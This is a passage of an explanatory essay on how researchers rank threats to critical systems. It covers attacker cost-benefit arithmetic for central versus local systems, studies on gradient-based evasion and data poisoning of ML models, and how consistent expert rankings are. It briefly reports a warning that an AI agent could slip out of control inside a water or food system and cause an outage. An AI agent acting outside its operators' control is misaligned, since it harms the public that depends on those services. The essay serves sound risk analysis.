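Suppose a power cut lasts half a day and affects a million people, a tenth of whom have no backup. It causes 50,000 person-days of disruption. An attack on a benefits system that pays 200,000 people, half of whom have no savings, causes a million person-days if repairs take ten days. By this measure, the benefits system is the more valuable target, although it serves fewer people. But the measure gives every day equal weight, and half a day without electricity can kill someone who depends on a ventilator at home.

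A supplier becomes a more valuable target when more institutions depend on it. In the shared-model scenario of Abtahi and colleagues, an attacker would gain far more by attacking the supplier than by attacking any one hospital that buys its model.

Some targets also have symbolic value. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it struck Amazon's data centres in the Gulf because the company supported the US military, a motive that has little to do with how many local customers would lose service. A family that hides a television, by contrast, cares only about its own payment. Researchers therefore have to estimate a target's value separately for each kind of attacker.

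A central system may attract stronger attackers but can also afford better protection. Suppose a central system is worth €10 million to a criminal, and an attack costs €2 million and succeeds 10 per cent of the time. The criminal can expect to lose €1 million. If ten local systems are worth €1 million each, and attacking one costs €100,000 and succeeds 30 per cent of the time, the criminal can expect to gain €200,000 from each attack and will prefer the local systems. But a hostile state that values disrupting the central system at €100 million could expect to gain €8 million by attacking it.

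Splitting a central system into local ones removes the state's reason to attack, but it may help the criminal. Small operators can rarely afford a good security team. If ten of them run the same software, the criminal might repeat the first attack on each of the others for €10,000. Attacking all ten would then cost €190,000, with an expected gain of €2.81 million. Local systems are safer if they differ enough that each needs a new attack.

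Mandia expects a major attack to hit a few specific targets or one industry, because attackers would not want to use up their best methods on everything. States also have to consider retaliation. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, told Axios that the United States might respond to a cyberattack with action outside cyberspace. That risk could make even a very valuable target unattractive.

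Nakasone also warned that a state that has broken into food or water systems, but does not yet intend to disrupt them, might cause an outage by accident if it lost control of an AI agent. A ranking based only on attackers' motives would leave out this risk.

### Worst outcomes and observed attacks

Researchers disagree about whether to rank threats by the worst they could do or by what attackers are known to do. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) take the second view in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. A gradient, calculated from a model's internal numbers, measures how strongly each input affects the result. Many laboratory attacks use gradients to find the smallest change that will fool a model. Apruzzese and colleagues report abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics instead.

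Their material includes 100 web pages that imitated trusted sites and evaded detection, and entries to a 2021 contest in fooling such detectors. None of these examples involves allocation systems, but the officials in Colombia and the doctors in Germany who manipulated such systems did not need gradients either.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about programs that detect intruders in computer networks. It cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a program. Outsiders normally cannot see the internal numbers of the models these programs use, and the programs are not built to answer outsiders' queries.

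Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, turn this view into a ranking for an average company. They consider manipulated inputs a realistic threat when the attacker has little or partial knowledge of the model. They call poisoning unrealistic, or impractical if it requires full knowledge, and set its probability at about zero. These ratings are their own judgement. They also argue that attackers usually have an easier route. For example, someone who can secretly alter a medical scan to fool a diagnostic model could probably change the diagnosis in the patient's record instead.

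They also calculate when it is worth making a model resistant to attack if this costs some accuracy. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of cases that are attacks, and z the accuracy lost. If every attack fools the ordinary model and none fools the resistant one, and all errors cost the same, the resistant model is worthwhile only when

z < A × p.

If the standard model is 95 per cent accurate and attacks occur in 1 per cent of cases, the resistant model must be at least 94.05 per cent accurate to be worth using. That allows a loss of less than one percentage point in accuracy, even before accounting for the cost of training.

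Raff and colleagues acknowledge that the result changes if attacks do more harm than ordinary errors. In their fuller formula, if a successful attack does ten times as much harm, the acceptable loss of accuracy rises to about 8.7 points. A benefits agency loses about the same amount on an undeserved payment whether it results from fraud or a mistake. A grid operator could lose far more from an attack timed to do damage than from a random error, so it has a stronger case for using a resistant model.

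The main reply is that rare or hidden attacks may leave no record. If an attack has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, there is a 36 per cent chance of seeing none in 20 years. And if investigators discover only one poisoned model in ten, there is a 35 per cent chance that ten such attacks would leave no record. Abtahi and colleagues think that clinical AI will eventually be poisoned and that some attacks might never be discovered.

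This reply is sound, but it can justify concern about almost any imagined attack. A lack of recorded attacks is stronger evidence that none has happened when an attack would be obvious. The absence of known blackouts from false data injection is therefore better evidence than the absence of known poisoning in organ allocation, which would be hard to detect.

Operators can collect better evidence themselves. Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of a model's decisions to estimate an upper limit on how common attacks are. If 1 per cent of decisions involved an attack, a sample of 300 would have only about a 5 per cent chance of containing none. The method works only if the checkers can recognise an attack, and it cannot measure the risk of a single disaster that has not happened yet.

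Researchers can also rank threats by who has the access needed to carry them out. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (2024) used data from 271 people who work with AI, recruited in 2023, to compare the access to data and models that researchers commonly assume with conditions in industry. If an attack needs access that only people inside the company have, it should rank lower as a threat from outsiders, however much damage it could do.

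The two views also leave out incidents that are larger than everyday fraud but smaller than a catastrophe. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that much of the thinking about AI risk concentrates on extreme futures, although many medium-sized incidents, including accidents as well as attacks, could add up to a very large cost. A hundred incidents that cost $50 million each would do $5 billion of damage, yet none would come near the survey's threshold for a catastrophe. Jackson therefore puts much of his emphasis on recovering quickly, which also helps when nobody predicted the attack.

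Known attacks are useful for planning an allocation system's routine checks, since easy, familiar frauds are likely to continue. But they are a poor basis for deciding how many backups to keep, because one unprecedented failure could do more harm than decades of fraud.

### How well the rankings agree

The rankings disagree most visibly about data poisoning:

| Source | What it assessed | Rating of data poisoning |
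|---|---|---|
| Caldwell and colleagues | AI-related crime in general | Middle group |
| Shapira and colleagues | Infected phones in a mobile network | First |
| Raff and colleagues | Threats to an average company | Unrealistic or impractical |
| Abtahi and colleagues | Mostly hospital insiders | High or critical priority |

Much of this disagreement comes from different threat models. For example, a hospital technician who enters training data as part of the job does not face the obstacles that stop an outsider. The sources also rate different things. A threat ranked by possible deaths can be a high priority even when its probability is close to zero. Operators who use one of these rankings should first check that it is based on the kind of attacker they face.

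Experts also disagree within a single study. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating of vulnerability as a consensus if at least 90 per cent of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent exactly on it. When the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81 per cent of the ratings met this standard, compared with 14 per cent when it was "moderately vulnerable". On severity, the experts differed most over the chance of a catastrophe, which matters most in a ranking by worst outcome.

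The experts may also be too pessimistic as a group. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues found that their results were broadly within a factor of ten of those from forecasting platforms. A tenfold error would be enough to reverse the order of the reservoir's two threats.

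No one appears to have tested any of these rankings against later incidents. Shapira and colleagues found that the engineers who had filled in the questionnaires agreed with the results. Three outside experts, who discussed each case together after seeing the scores, rated the method's accuracy at 9 out of 10 on average. The rankings therefore seemed sensible to knowledgeable people, but those people could all share the same mistaken belief about what attackers will do.

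The 2025 survey's forecasts run until September 2030, when researchers can compare them with what happened, but a single outcome cannot show whether a 21 per cent forecast was right. If no catastrophe happens, a 2 per cent forecast would look better, but the 21 per cent forecast could still have been reasonable.

Smaller attacks would allow a better test because they are more common. Each January, an agency could record how many cases of each kind it expects its audits to find, then compare those predictions with the actual counts in December. For rare attacks, many operators would have to pool their records. Across 1,000 similar water systems over five years, a yearly break-in probability of 0.001 would produce about five break-ins, and a probability of 0.05 would produce about 250. Researchers could tell the two probabilities apart even from an incomplete count, provided operators were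 willing to report their break-ins.
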